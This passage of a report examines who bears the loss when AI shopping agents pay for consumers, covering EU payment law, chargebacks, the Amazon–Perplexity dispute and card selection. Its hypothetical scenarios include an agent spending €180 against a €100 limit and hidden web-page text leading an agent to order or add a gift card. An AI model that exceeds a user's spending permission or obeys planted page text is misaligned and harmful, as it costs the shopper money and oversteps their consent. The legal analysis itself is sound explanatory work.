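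- Banks can skip authentication for some small or low-risk payments. Under the current technical standards, this includes online payments of up to €30, until the payments since the last check pass €100 in total or five in number. An agent that spent €25 a week would need a new fingerprint about once a month.

Electronic Payments International places agent payments somewhere between the two established types of payment, those started by the consumer and those started by the shop. The law firm Ashurst expects strong customer authentication to apply whenever an agent starts a payment or sets up a mandate with a shop, unless an exemption covers it.

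Banks also have a financial reason to ask for the fingerprint. If a bank skips authentication and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. The new regulation applies this rule even when the bank used a permitted exemption. A cautious bank in Cyprus may therefore prefer agents that ask before every purchase, which would limit the fully delegated shopping covered in Mastercard's survey.

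### The agent spends €180 against a €100 limit

The answer depends largely on who knew about the limit. Under the new regulation, banks must let customers set a maximum for each payment or for a period, and must refuse any payment that exceeds it. If the shopper had set the €100 limit with the bank, the bank should have refused the €180 payment and would struggle to justify keeping the shopper's money. The agent couldn't quickly get the limit raised either, because an online increase requires strong customer authentication and takes effect after four hours, unless the customer has changed or switched off the delay.

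Who bears the loss is less clear if the shopper gave the limit only to the agent. The shopper can argue that their consent ended at €100. The new regulation supports this, because it treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party started or changed it without the user's consent. The bank can reply that, under its contract, any payment made with the agent's token counts as consent, and that the limit was only between the shopper and the agent's operator. Customers and banks can agree on how consent is given, so the wording of the contract could decide the case. The shopper has a stronger case if the limit is in a signed record, such as Verifiable Intent, that the bank or network could have checked before the payment went through.

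The bank has to prove that the payment was authorised, and a record of correct authentication isn't necessarily enough. The new regulation also requires the bank to ask the customer what happened before reaching a conclusion. This puts the customer in a fairly good position, since the bank may not have the agent's chat history.

If the payment was unauthorised, the bank has to refund the full €180, not just the €80 above the limit. The shopper would presumably have to return the shoes. Customers may have to bear up to €50 when a card or its security details are lost, stolen or misused, but an agent that overspends with its own token doesn't clearly fit that description. Customers also don't have to bear the €50 if they couldn't have noticed the problem before the payment.

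A customer who was grossly negligent can lose the whole amount. The new regulation's example is someone who keeps their security details next to the card, where others can easily read them. A bank might argue that a shopper was also grossly negligent if they gave their card number and banking password to an unregistered, home-made agent. It would be harder for the bank to argue this if the agent was registered and the bank had approved its token.

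Even if the payment counts as authorised, the shopper may have another way to get the money back. Under the 2015 directive, a customer can claim a refund of a payment made through the shop, as card payments are, if the authorisation didn't fix the exact amount and the amount was higher than the customer could reasonably have expected. The customer has eight weeks to ask, and the bank then has ten business days to pay or explain its refusal. A shopper who set a limit of €100 could reasonably expect a charge of €99, even if the shoes were on sale for €60 elsewhere, but not a charge of €180. The bank's contract can exclude this right in some cases where the customer gave permission directly to the bank, and approving limits with a passkey might count as giving such permission.

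The bank may then want its money back from the agent's operator. The new regulation gives it a claim against payment initiation services, which are licensed firms that start payments from accounts held at other banks. These firms must not change the amount or the payee, and must immediately compensate the bank for unauthorised payments they are liable for. It is unclear whether the operator of an agent that pays with a card token would count as one. If not, the bank would have to rely on a contract with the operator or on general law.

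### It buys the wrong size within the limit

Suppose the agent pays €89 for size 44 when the customer asked for size 42. The payment is almost certainly authorised, because authorisation under payment law depends on whether the customer consented to the payment, and the amount, shop and agent were all within the customer's permission. Under the new regulation, disputes about the purchase itself are between the customer and the shop, so the bank owes no refund.

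The shopper can probably still return the shoes. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives people 14 days from delivery to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason. The shop has to refund the price and standard delivery, though it can wait until it has the shoes or proof that the customer has sent them. The customer usually pays the return postage, but the shop has to cover it if it sent size 44 when the agent had ordered 42. So for shoes, a dispute over whether the shop or the agent got the size wrong is mostly about who pays a few euros of postage.

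The right has exceptions, and these cover a good part of what people might ask an agent to buy:

| What the agent bought by mistake | Can the customer withdraw? |
|---|---|
| Running shoes | yes |
| Dishwasher tablets | yes |
| Non-prescription medicine | usually not after breaking the seal |
| Fresh food | no |
| Shoes made to order | no |
| A hotel room or coffee tasting on a set date | no |
| A flight | no |

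An agent that books a hotel for the wrong weekend could cost the customer several hundred euros, with no refund unless the hotel's terms allow one. Giving the customer final approval is therefore much more useful for a hotel booking than for dishwasher tablets, which can be sent back.

When an agent goes through the checkout, only the agent may see the notices that the shop must give the customer. If the shop doesn't inform the customer of the right to withdraw, the 14-day withdrawal period can grow by up to a year. The shop must also make clear, just before the order, that placing it creates an obligation to pay, and a customer who wasn't told this may not be bound by the contract. A court could reasonably treat a notice shown to the agent as given to the customer, since the customer chose to use the agent, but the directive doesn't settle the point. A confirmation email to the customer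 would help the shop with the notice about withdrawal but would come too late for the one about payment.

The shopper might also want the agent's operator to pay for the postage or the lost hotel booking. Whether the operator has to depends mainly on its terms and national contract law. New EU rules on product liability apply to software released from 9 December 2026, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not money wasted on the wrong purchase. They could apply if an agent ordered a medicine that harmed someone.

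### It pays a false shop

Now suppose the agent pays €89 for the shoes on a website that criminals have set up, and the shoes never arrive. The right to withdraw is of little use against a seller who has disappeared.

If the shopper had named three permitted shops and the false shop wasn't one of them, the payment was outside the permission, and the shopper can make the same argument as for the €180 payment. If the agent could choose any shop, the payment looks authorised, because the agent acted within its permission even though it was deceived.

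The new regulation leaves some room to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Under it, courts should consider the conditions in which the customer gave consent, but a payment can still be authorised when that consent rested on "manipulated premises". If hidden text on a web page made the agent place the order, the shopper could argue that the criminals who wrote the text had started or changed the payment without consent. This argument is stronger when planted text adds a gift card to the basket than when a false shop advertises cheap shoes, because in the second case the agent was at least acting on the shopper's request.

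The new regulation adds a refund for one kind of authorised payment. Consumers can recover their money if a fraudster pretended to be their own bank, provided that they promptly tell the bank and report the fraud to the police. A payment to a fake shoe shop doesn't qualify. Lawmakers limited the refund because they thought that covering every fraud would cost banks too much and make customers careless. The concern about carelessness is weaker when an agent makes the purchase, because the customer isn't there to be careful, although they did choose the agent and set its limits.

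According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, online platforms where a fraud started will in certain cases also have to reimburse banks that have refunded their customers. This would not help the Limassol shopper if the bank had no duty to refund the payment.

British customers have more protection when they pay by bank transfer. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators could model rules for agents on the British rules for transfers to fraudsters. Those rules require the customer's payment firm to refund most victims, up to £85,000, and split the cost equally with the firm that received the money. Freshfields warns that if similar rules covered agents, payment firms could face large losses, because agents can approve many payments very quickly. A card customer in Cyprus cheated by a fake shop would more likely rely on a chargeback.

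### Chargebacks

A chargeback is a refund under the card network's own rules. The customer complains to the issuer, which uses the network to reclaim the money from the acquirer, and the acquirer takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the claim with evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the two banks can't agree, Mastercard decides. The customer generally has a few months to complain, but needs a reason that the network recognises, such as an unauthorised payment, missing goods or goods that don't match their description.

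The €89 paid to the false shop is a good case for a chargeback, because the shoes never arrived. It doesn't matter whether a person or an agent fell for the trick. If the criminals have emptied their account, the acquirer that accepted them as a shop usually loses the money. This seems fair, since the acquirer had a chance to check the shop and the shopper's bank didn't.

If an agent orders shoes in the wrong size, the shopper has a weak case for a chargeback. The shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered, and the network's rules don't treat that as a fault. The shopper could use a chargeback only if they later returned the shoes and the shop kept the money.

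The shopper's bank could bear the loss on the €180 payment. The network's rules usually protect shops that use strong customer authentication against chargebacks for fraud. If the shopper used a passkey and the payment still counts as unauthorised, the law may require the bank to refund the shopper even though it can't recover the money from the shop. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects banks to worry about such liability when they decide whether to let customers pay through agents.

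Mastercard's published plans deal mainly with evidence. Neither Verifiable Intent nor the company's UK test environment for shops gives customers a right to a refund when an agent makes a poor choice. Under the new regulation, a card network such as Mastercard is liable for losses caused by its failure to provide the services needed for strong customer authentication, up to the amount of the payment.

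American Express has done more than provide evidence. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that its agent system, launched in April 2026, includes the first purchase protection for agents from a card scheme. If it was the first, Mastercard had nothing equivalent at the time. American Express can offer this protection more easily because it issues many of its own cards and can decide to bear the cost. Mastercard would have to persuade thousands of banks to do so or pay for it itself.

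Ashurst expects shops and payment firms to face more refunds, chargebacks and other disputes in the near term. Even a low error rate could be expensive for them. If 1% of agent purchases led to a complaint and each complaint took a bank employee half an hour to handle, a million purchases would create 5,000 hours of work. The bank earns at most 27 cents in interchange on an €89 credit card payment.

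### New EU rules and the regulators

The Council adopted its position on the new regulation on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) explained a few days later that the European Parliament still had to vote on the text, and that it would become law only after it was signed and published. The chair of the Parliament's economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting it unchanged.

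Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, a news agency report, says the new rules will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication. If the EU published the regulation in January 2027, they would apply from some point between July and October 2028. Disputes over agents in Cyprus would therefore fall under a 2015 directive for most of the time left before 2030.

The EU reform doesn't solve the main problem either. According to an article from the British Retail Consortium, a retailers' lobby, it still assumes that a person started the purchase. That is largely true of the requirement to approve a specific amount and payee. The rules on consent and proof are more flexible, and a court could apply them to an agent without much difficulty.

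All payment firms will have to take part in out-of-court dispute resolution if the consumer chooses it, according to the European Parliament. This is a practical improvement, because few people would go to court over €89. Decisions from the bodies that settle these disputes could be the first real indication of how the rules apply to agents.

The European Banking Authority, which writes the technical standards on authentication, doesn't seem to have issued guidance on agent payments. In November 2025 it reviewed how the EU's AI Act affects banks and payment firms and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, Regulation Tomorrow reports. That doesn't rule out later guidance on agents. The authority has a year under the new regulation to draft new authentication standards, including exemptions, and could address agents there. An exemption for agents that buy within signed limits would remove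 the largest legal obstacle to fully delegated purchases.

Guidance from the Central Bank of Cyprus could help local banks apply the rules to agents, but it couldn't override those rules. The new regulation lets member states, including Cyprus, give customers more generous refund rights than the EU minimum.

British authorities have been more open about the need for change. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) promised to consider whether agent payments need new or different regulation, which Payment Expert (2026) called its most concrete commitment on the subject yet. In July, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026).

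Pinsent Masons quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raising similar concerns about how users give consent, "especially for multiple transactions", and who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent ones. The €180 payment and the false shop are hardest to decide on these two points.

### Will three G20 regulators issue guidance?

Mastercard's report predicts that at least three G20 financial regulators will issue formal guidance on AI agents by 2030. According to Payment Expert, the guidance would cover how agents are registered, authorised, monitored and held accountable. The report calls this "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks make before they open an account.

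No financial regulator in Britain or the EU seems to have issued guidance of this kind by early December 2026. The closest is a March publication from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which, according to The Payments Association, confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases by agents. The authority isn't a financial regulator, and confirming that existing law applies doesn't explain how to register an agent.

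The prediction will probably still come true. The G20 includes 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and many of the countries have several financial regulators. Only three of these regulators have to act in about three years, and the FCA is already considering doing so. Guidance is also much quicker to produce than a law. Read strictly, the prediction could fail if regulators publish advice on consent and liability but leave registration to the card networks.

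Registration would suit Mastercard, which already runs a registry of agents. But it wouldn't have prevented the three wrong purchases, since a registered agent could have made any of them. In the case of the false shop, the bank needed to know more about the seller than about the agent.

### Will payments state who is liable?

The report also predicts that by 2030 agent payments will carry machine-readable "liability warranties" setting out who is accountable if something goes wrong. For example, the operator of the Limassol shopper's agent might attach a signed promise to cover any amount above the shopper's limit. The bank's software could check for this promise before approving the payment, and refuse agents that don't provide one.

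Companies would first have to agree on who pays, which is harder than the technology, since Verifiable Intent already attaches signed statements to a purchase. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) warns that the AI provider, the wallet, the bank and the shop may each describe themselves as a mere technical intermediary, so that every contract makes someone else responsible. The law firm also sees a danger in putting all the risk on one side, because customers won't trust agents if they bear the risk of every technically permitted payment, and agents may be too expensive to offer if providers bear the cost of every surprise.

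A warranty also couldn't take away a customer's legal rights. The new regulation voids any contract term that makes it harder for consumers to prove their case, or easier for the issuer to prove its own. A bank would therefore still have to prove that a payment was authorised, even with a statement that "the customer accepts all purchases by this agent". The warranties would be more useful for dividing losses between companies.

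These warranties would also work better for facts that software can check, such as whether a payment exceeded its limit, than for questions of judgement, such as whether the agent should have noticed that a shop was fake. Some agent payments could well carry them by 2030, particularly payments between businesses, which can negotiate their own terms. It is much less likely that most consumer payments will, because banks, networks and AI companies would have to agree on a shared standard and accept liabilities that none of them has had to accept so far.

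## What would shops and banks have to change?

For an agent to buy running shoes for the Limassol shopper, the shop needs a product page the agent can understand, and it has to let the agent check out. The shopper's bank has less to change before it can approve the payment, but it could lose the business if the agent chooses another bank's card.

### A product page that an agent can read

An agent can read the page the shoe shop shows its customers, but it has to work out whether the price includes delivery and whether "in stock" applies to size 42. Machine-readable data reduces the guesswork by giving each fact a label and a fixed format. The shop can put the data in the page's code, where customers don't see it, or supply it in a separate file.

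| | What a person sees | What an agent could read |
|---|---|---|
| Price | "Now only €89!" | 89.00 euros, including tax and delivery within Cyprus |
| Stock | "In stock" | size 42: three pairs; size 44: none; updated at 10:05 |
| Size | "Fits small" | EU 42, inner length 27 cm, standard width |
| Returns | a link to the shop's terms | 14 days from delivery; the customer pays the postage |
| Sustainability | a green leaf | upper 60% recycled polyester; certificate number, certifier and expiry date |

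If a shop keeps its stock figures up to date, the agent won't order a pair of shoes that sold out yesterday. An agent that knows the shopper has wide feet can also rule out shoes that are too narrow if the shop lists their width.

The green leaf is the hardest part to turn into useful data, because a shop can draw one on anything. If the shop supplies a certificate number, the agent can look it up in the certifier's register and check that the manufacturer, model and material match the shoes and that the certificate hasn't expired. This works only if software can search the register, and the certificate covers only what the certifier examined. A certificate for recycled polyester in the upper, for example, is no evidence about the rubber sole or the wages at the factory.

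Most other claims on the page have no such outside check, so tidy data can still be false.

Shops may not need to hurry, because many already publish prices and stock levels in this form for search engines, and most of the agents' orders that Forter counted in late November went through ordinary web pages. Better data would mainly reduce mistakes, which matters more to a shop that sells shoes in ten sizes and three widths than to one that sells gift vouchers.

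### Testing a shop in Proto

Retailers can use Proto, Mastercard's test environment, to find such mistakes before their customers do. Payment Expert's *Mastercard launches UK sandbox for AI payment agents* (2026) gave August as the launch date, and Proto was open by the time Mastercard published its forecast in September.

A retailer can use Proto to check whether agents find its products and interpret them correctly, according to Rolfe in *Mastercard selects UK to test agentic AI commerce*. It can also try out payments, customer controls and disputes under simulated conditions. FStech's *Mastercard to launch agentic AI sandbox in UK for retailers and FIs* adds that retailers can test whether their plans for disputes would still work at scale. The shoe shop might discover that an agent keeps choosing the wrong size because the page lists American sizes first. It could then see how its two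 customer service staff would cope with 50 complaints in a day instead of five.

The results depend on which agents take part. If a shop passes with an agent that Mastercard supplies, that is only weak evidence that it would pass with Muse, which may read the same page differently. Proto is also part of Agent Suite, Mastercard's package of software and advice for retailers, so Mastercard both runs the test and sells help to shops that do badly in it.

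Alongside Proto, Mastercard announced an agent for handling disputes, which it hopes will settle complaints before they become chargebacks. If it works, it could save shops and banks a good deal of staff time.

### Why a shop might refuse agents

Some shops would rather keep agents out. Amazon has the most obvious reason, since it earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Brands pay for a place at the top of a page because people look there, and SiliconANGLE (2025) points out that targeted advertising no longer works if no person is looking at the products. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a "Sponsored" label even made AI agents slightly less likely to choose a product.

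If agents did a tenth of the shopping on Amazon, and advertisers paid nothing to reach them, Amazon would lose about $6.8 billion a year. If they placed 0.4% of orders, the highest estimate for November 2026, it would lose about $270 million. Agents cost Amazon little now, so it seems to be defending itself against larger losses later.

Shops would also lose information about their customers. A shop can see which brands, colours and prices people consider while browsing its site, but if an agent compares shoes elsewhere, the shop sees only the order. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised pages and ignore people's shopping history when showing them products. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes a wider fight over who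 will control the relationship with the customer.

Shops may also sell fewer extras to agents. If one in five of a shoe shop's customers adds a €12 pair of socks at the checkout, the socks add an average of €2.40 to each order. An agent told to buy shoes will probably ignore them.

A shop can also refuse agents without meaning to, simply by never updating the fraud filters it uses to block bots.

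Shops can give some agents more access than others. The shoe shop, for example, could let any agent read its product pages but take orders only from those with a registered signature. Mastercard promotes Agent Connect partly as a way for shops to decide which agents can access their products. Shops can also offer their own agent, which lets them keep control of the catalogue and the sales talk.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

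Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity in late 2024 to stop using its agents on the site. Perplexity agreed, SiliconANGLE reports, but started again with Comet. It also declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

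Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, alleging computer fraud because its Comet browser didn't disclose when it was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that threatened its advertising and upselling. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, Mondaq reports. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order later that month and threw it out on 4 August.

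The appeal turned on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out how the assistant works:

1. The customer asks the assistant to buy something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for moving around the site.
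4. The customer's computer, not Perplexity's, communicates with Amazon.

The American hacking law that Amazon relied on punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation. The judges took that word to mean a person and treated the assistant as a tool (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). This meant that the customer, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its argument that the assistant might not choose the best product or price. They wrote that a ban ["would impair consumer choice"](MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

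The ruling makes it harder to sue the makers of AI agents under hacking law, but Amazon can still block agents by technical means or rely on its terms of service. Cooley notes that the judges left room for a different result if an AI company's own servers contacted the shop's directly, or if the agent had more autonomy. TechSpot reports that Muse runs on computers in Meta's cloud, so Meta may be more exposed than Perplexity.

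The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon blocked Muse ten days later, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the app. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods, because they stay in secure storage.

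On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that the complaint relies on contract law, as does the block on Muse. Constantin also reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement was that those servers never contact Amazon's servers, the August ruling could lose much of its factual basis.

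Muse's users now see a pop-up stating that Amazon's customers agreed to conditions that unauthorised agents violate. Enforcing those conditions under contract law would be awkward for Amazon, because the most direct way would be to act against customers who are trying to buy from it.

As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on the amended complaint. Miller (2026) reported in *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* that the trial would start on 27 September 2027, but Judge Chesney chose that date before the appeals court ruled, so it could change. An American decision wouldn't bind a court in Cyprus.

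Amazon accepts AI shopping when it runs the agent. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that Amazon put an AI assistant in its search bar in May. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reports that Amazon is also testing "Buy for Me", a feature in its app that buys from other retailers, and has signalled that it may work with outside agents later. Amazon may be seeking better terms as much as a permanent ban.

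### What refusing agents could cost a shop

Unlike Amazon, most merchants welcomed shopping through AI while keeping control of their dealings with customers, according to September 2025 research cited in PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. A shop that doesn't accept AI agents may lose customers to one that does.

Mastercard's *Adopt with intent*, a study of Australian merchants, found that 44% were advocates of agentic commerce, while 40% had no clear strategy for it. Merchants also said what they thought their customers would accept:

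| Customers are comfortable letting AI | Merchants who believe this |
|---|---|
| recommend products | 78% |
| fill the basket and start the checkout | 73% |
| pay autonomously | 42% |

These figures describe merchants' beliefs, and Mastercard's summary doesn't say how many merchants took part. In most surveys that asked consumers about purchases made without their approval, one in ten or fewer accepted the idea. More than four in ten Australian merchants may therefore expect something that few of their customers want.

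Mastercard also suggests in its study that AI could influence nearly $1.5 trillion of Australian household spending by 2030. Australian households spend roughly that much in a year on everything, including rent and electricity, so either the figure covers several years or "influence" includes almost any contact with AI.

None of this measures the sales a shop loses by refusing agents, but the Black Friday figures give a rough limit. If agents placed 0.4% of orders, a shop with 10,000 orders a year would lose at most 40 by blocking them all, or one or two if agents placed one order in 6,150. Some of those customers would place the order themselves instead. Even if Mastercard's forecast came true in Britain, agents would handle only about 2% of online spending.

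Small shops probably have more to lose than Amazon if AI agents can't use them. Amazon's shoppers may open its app instead, where they already have an account, but someone who shops through an agent may never learn that the Limassol shoe shop exists. The shoe shop also has no advertising business to protect, so Amazon's policy is a poor model for it. Walmart, another large retailer, has taken a different approach from Amazon and connected its shop to Muse.

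### Choosing a card for each purchase

Banks have long competed to be "top of wallet", the card that a customer uses by habit or has saved as the default. Theodora Lau argues in Mastercard's report that an agent has no such habits. Payment Expert explains that an agent would compare cashback, interest rates, foreign transaction fees and fraud protection, then pick the payment method that best suits the customer's instructions. Branding would then have less influence on which card is used.

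Suppose the Limassol shopper has two credit cards. Card A pays 1% cashback but charges 2.5% on payments in a foreign currency. Card B pays 0.2% cashback and has no foreign currency fee. The shopper can buy the same €89 shoes in Limassol or from a Swedish shop that charges in kronor.

| Where the shoes come from | Card A | Card B | Better card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limassol | gains €0.89 | gains €0.18 | A |
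| Sweden | loses €1.34 | gains €0.18 | B |

An agent that knew both cards' terms would choose the better card each time, but the shopper would gain little. Mastercard's forecast implies about €1,400 of purchases a year for each user. If a quarter of that were in foreign currencies, switching between the cards would earn €11.20 a year, about €6 more than the €5.25 from using Card A for everything.

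The issuer of Card A has more to worry about. The EU caps credit card interchange, so the issuer receives at most 27 cents on the €89 payment. After paying the cashback, it loses 62 cents on the Limassol shoes, but it makes €1.60 on the Swedish pair because of the foreign fee. The bank can afford the cashback partly because some customers use the card for both kinds of purchase, whereas an agent would bring it only the ones that lose money.

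The bank could respond by cutting the cashback or adding an annual fee. An agent that compares cards only at the checkout would ignore the fee, since the shopper has already paid it. But Mastercard predicts that by 2030 agents will reorganise the whole wallet to suit the customer's goals. Such an agent would work out that having Card A as well as Card B gains the customer €8.40 a year, and would advise against paying a €20 annual fee for it.

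Loyalty schemes could become more expensive for banks, because an agent would collect and spend the points that some customers forget. Points valid only at certain shops would be harder for an agent to value than cashback, because their worth depends on what the customer plans to buy next.

### Who decides which card comes first?

The argument for a scorecard works only if the agent has several cards to compare and no reason to favour one. With Agent Pay, the customer has to link each card, and many people will probably link only the one they already use. They would still be choosing a card by habit, but when they set up the agent instead of at each checkout. The habit might even become stronger, because they would no longer see their other cards each time they buy something. Banks could start paying bonuses to have their card linked first, much as they pay for new customers now.

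The AI company could also influence which card the agent chooses, because it might have a contract with one of the banks. Meta, for example, could charge banks to list their cards first. Few shoppers would notice paying €1.50 more with one card than with another. They would be better protected if they could set a rule, such as "always use the cheapest card", and if the receipt showed what each card would have cost.

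Lau's argument is based on reasoning about how software behaves, and Payment Expert's account contains no data on agents choosing between real cards. In the experiments on products, some models favoured items because of their position on the page, which gives some reason for caution.

If agents do compare cards, banks will have to publish their fees, rewards and protections as data, just as shops publish sizes. On Mastercard's page for the report, Lau describes trust in this setting as having ["machine-readable terms"](Mastercard's *Future of shopping and payments*).

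Banks would also have to change how they contact customers. Lau notes that agents don't respond to push notifications or use telephone customer service as people do, so a bank that needs an answer has to know whether to ask the agent or the customer.

Checks for financial crime are also designed for human customers. Garima Chaudhary of Thetaray, which works on AI for detecting financial crime, told Payment Expert that banks would have to learn what behaviour is normal for an agent. An agent that splits a shopping list might routinely order from three shops within a minute, which would be odd for a person.

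### Paying without a card

An agent that compares cards could also consider a bank transfer. If transfers cost the shoe shop less than cards, the shop might take 30 cents off the €89 price for anyone who pays that way. Few people would change how they pay to save 30 cents, but an agent could easily switch to a transfer.

But a shopper who paid by transfer would lose Card A's cashback, which is worth 89 cents, so the agent should still use that card. With a card that pays no cashback, the agent would mainly have to weigh the discount against the ability to reclaim the €89 through a chargeback. If one unfamiliar shop in 100 never delivered, that ability would be worth about 89 cents per purchase, and the card would be the better choice. At one shop in 1,000, it would be worth only 9 cents, and the transfer would be better. The break-even point is about one in 300, assuming that every chargeback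 succeeds and the shopper can't recover a transfer.

A well-designed agent might therefore pay the supermarket by transfer and an unknown shoe shop by card. Card networks and issuers would then lose many of the routine payments that Mastercard expects people to delegate first, and keep the riskier ones. To allow transfers, though, the customer would have to link a bank account to the agent, and EU rules on approving the amount and payee apply to transfers as well.

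Stablecoins suit the Limassol shopper less well because the shopper would have to buy them first, perhaps exchange euros for a coin pegged to the dollar, and would not have a card network's chargeback protection. Stablecoins make more sense for tiny payments between programs. Mastercard could keep some of that business through Agent Pay for Machines, even when nobody uses a card.

### Who would gain and who would lose?

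| | Could gain | Could lose | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shops | customers who would not have found them | profit, if agents compare every price | mostly the opinion of companies that sell tools for agent shopping |
| Amazon | sales through its own agents | advertising and customer data | its advertising revenue is known, but the size of any loss is a guess |
| Issuers | payments, if their cards have the best terms | income from habit and foreign fees | Lau's prediction in Mastercard's report |
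| AI companies | fees and influence over the choice of shop and card | access to shops that block them | Amazon's block on Muse is a fact, but income from fees is still a hope |
| Card networks | more payments and sales of security services | payments that move to bank transfers | mostly Mastercard's own statements |

Mastercard has an interest in persuading shops that agents are coming, and Amazon in portraying other companies' agents as dangerous. Amazon is suing Perplexity, so Perplexity's account of Amazon's motives may also be biased. The court rulings and the block on Muse are better evidence, but they only show what judges will allow and what companies have done, not who will make money.

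AI companies may have the strongest position if people come to rely on one agent for all their shopping. If Meta charged shops 2% of each order, it would collect €1.78 on the €89 shoes, more than six times the maximum interchange an issuer can earn on the same payment. Large retailers could bargain for a lower fee by threatening to block the agent, as Amazon has done. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* speculates that OpenAI could instead leave the checkout to Amazon, and that the two companies would gain market power together. In either case, the Limassol shoe shop would have little influence over the terms.
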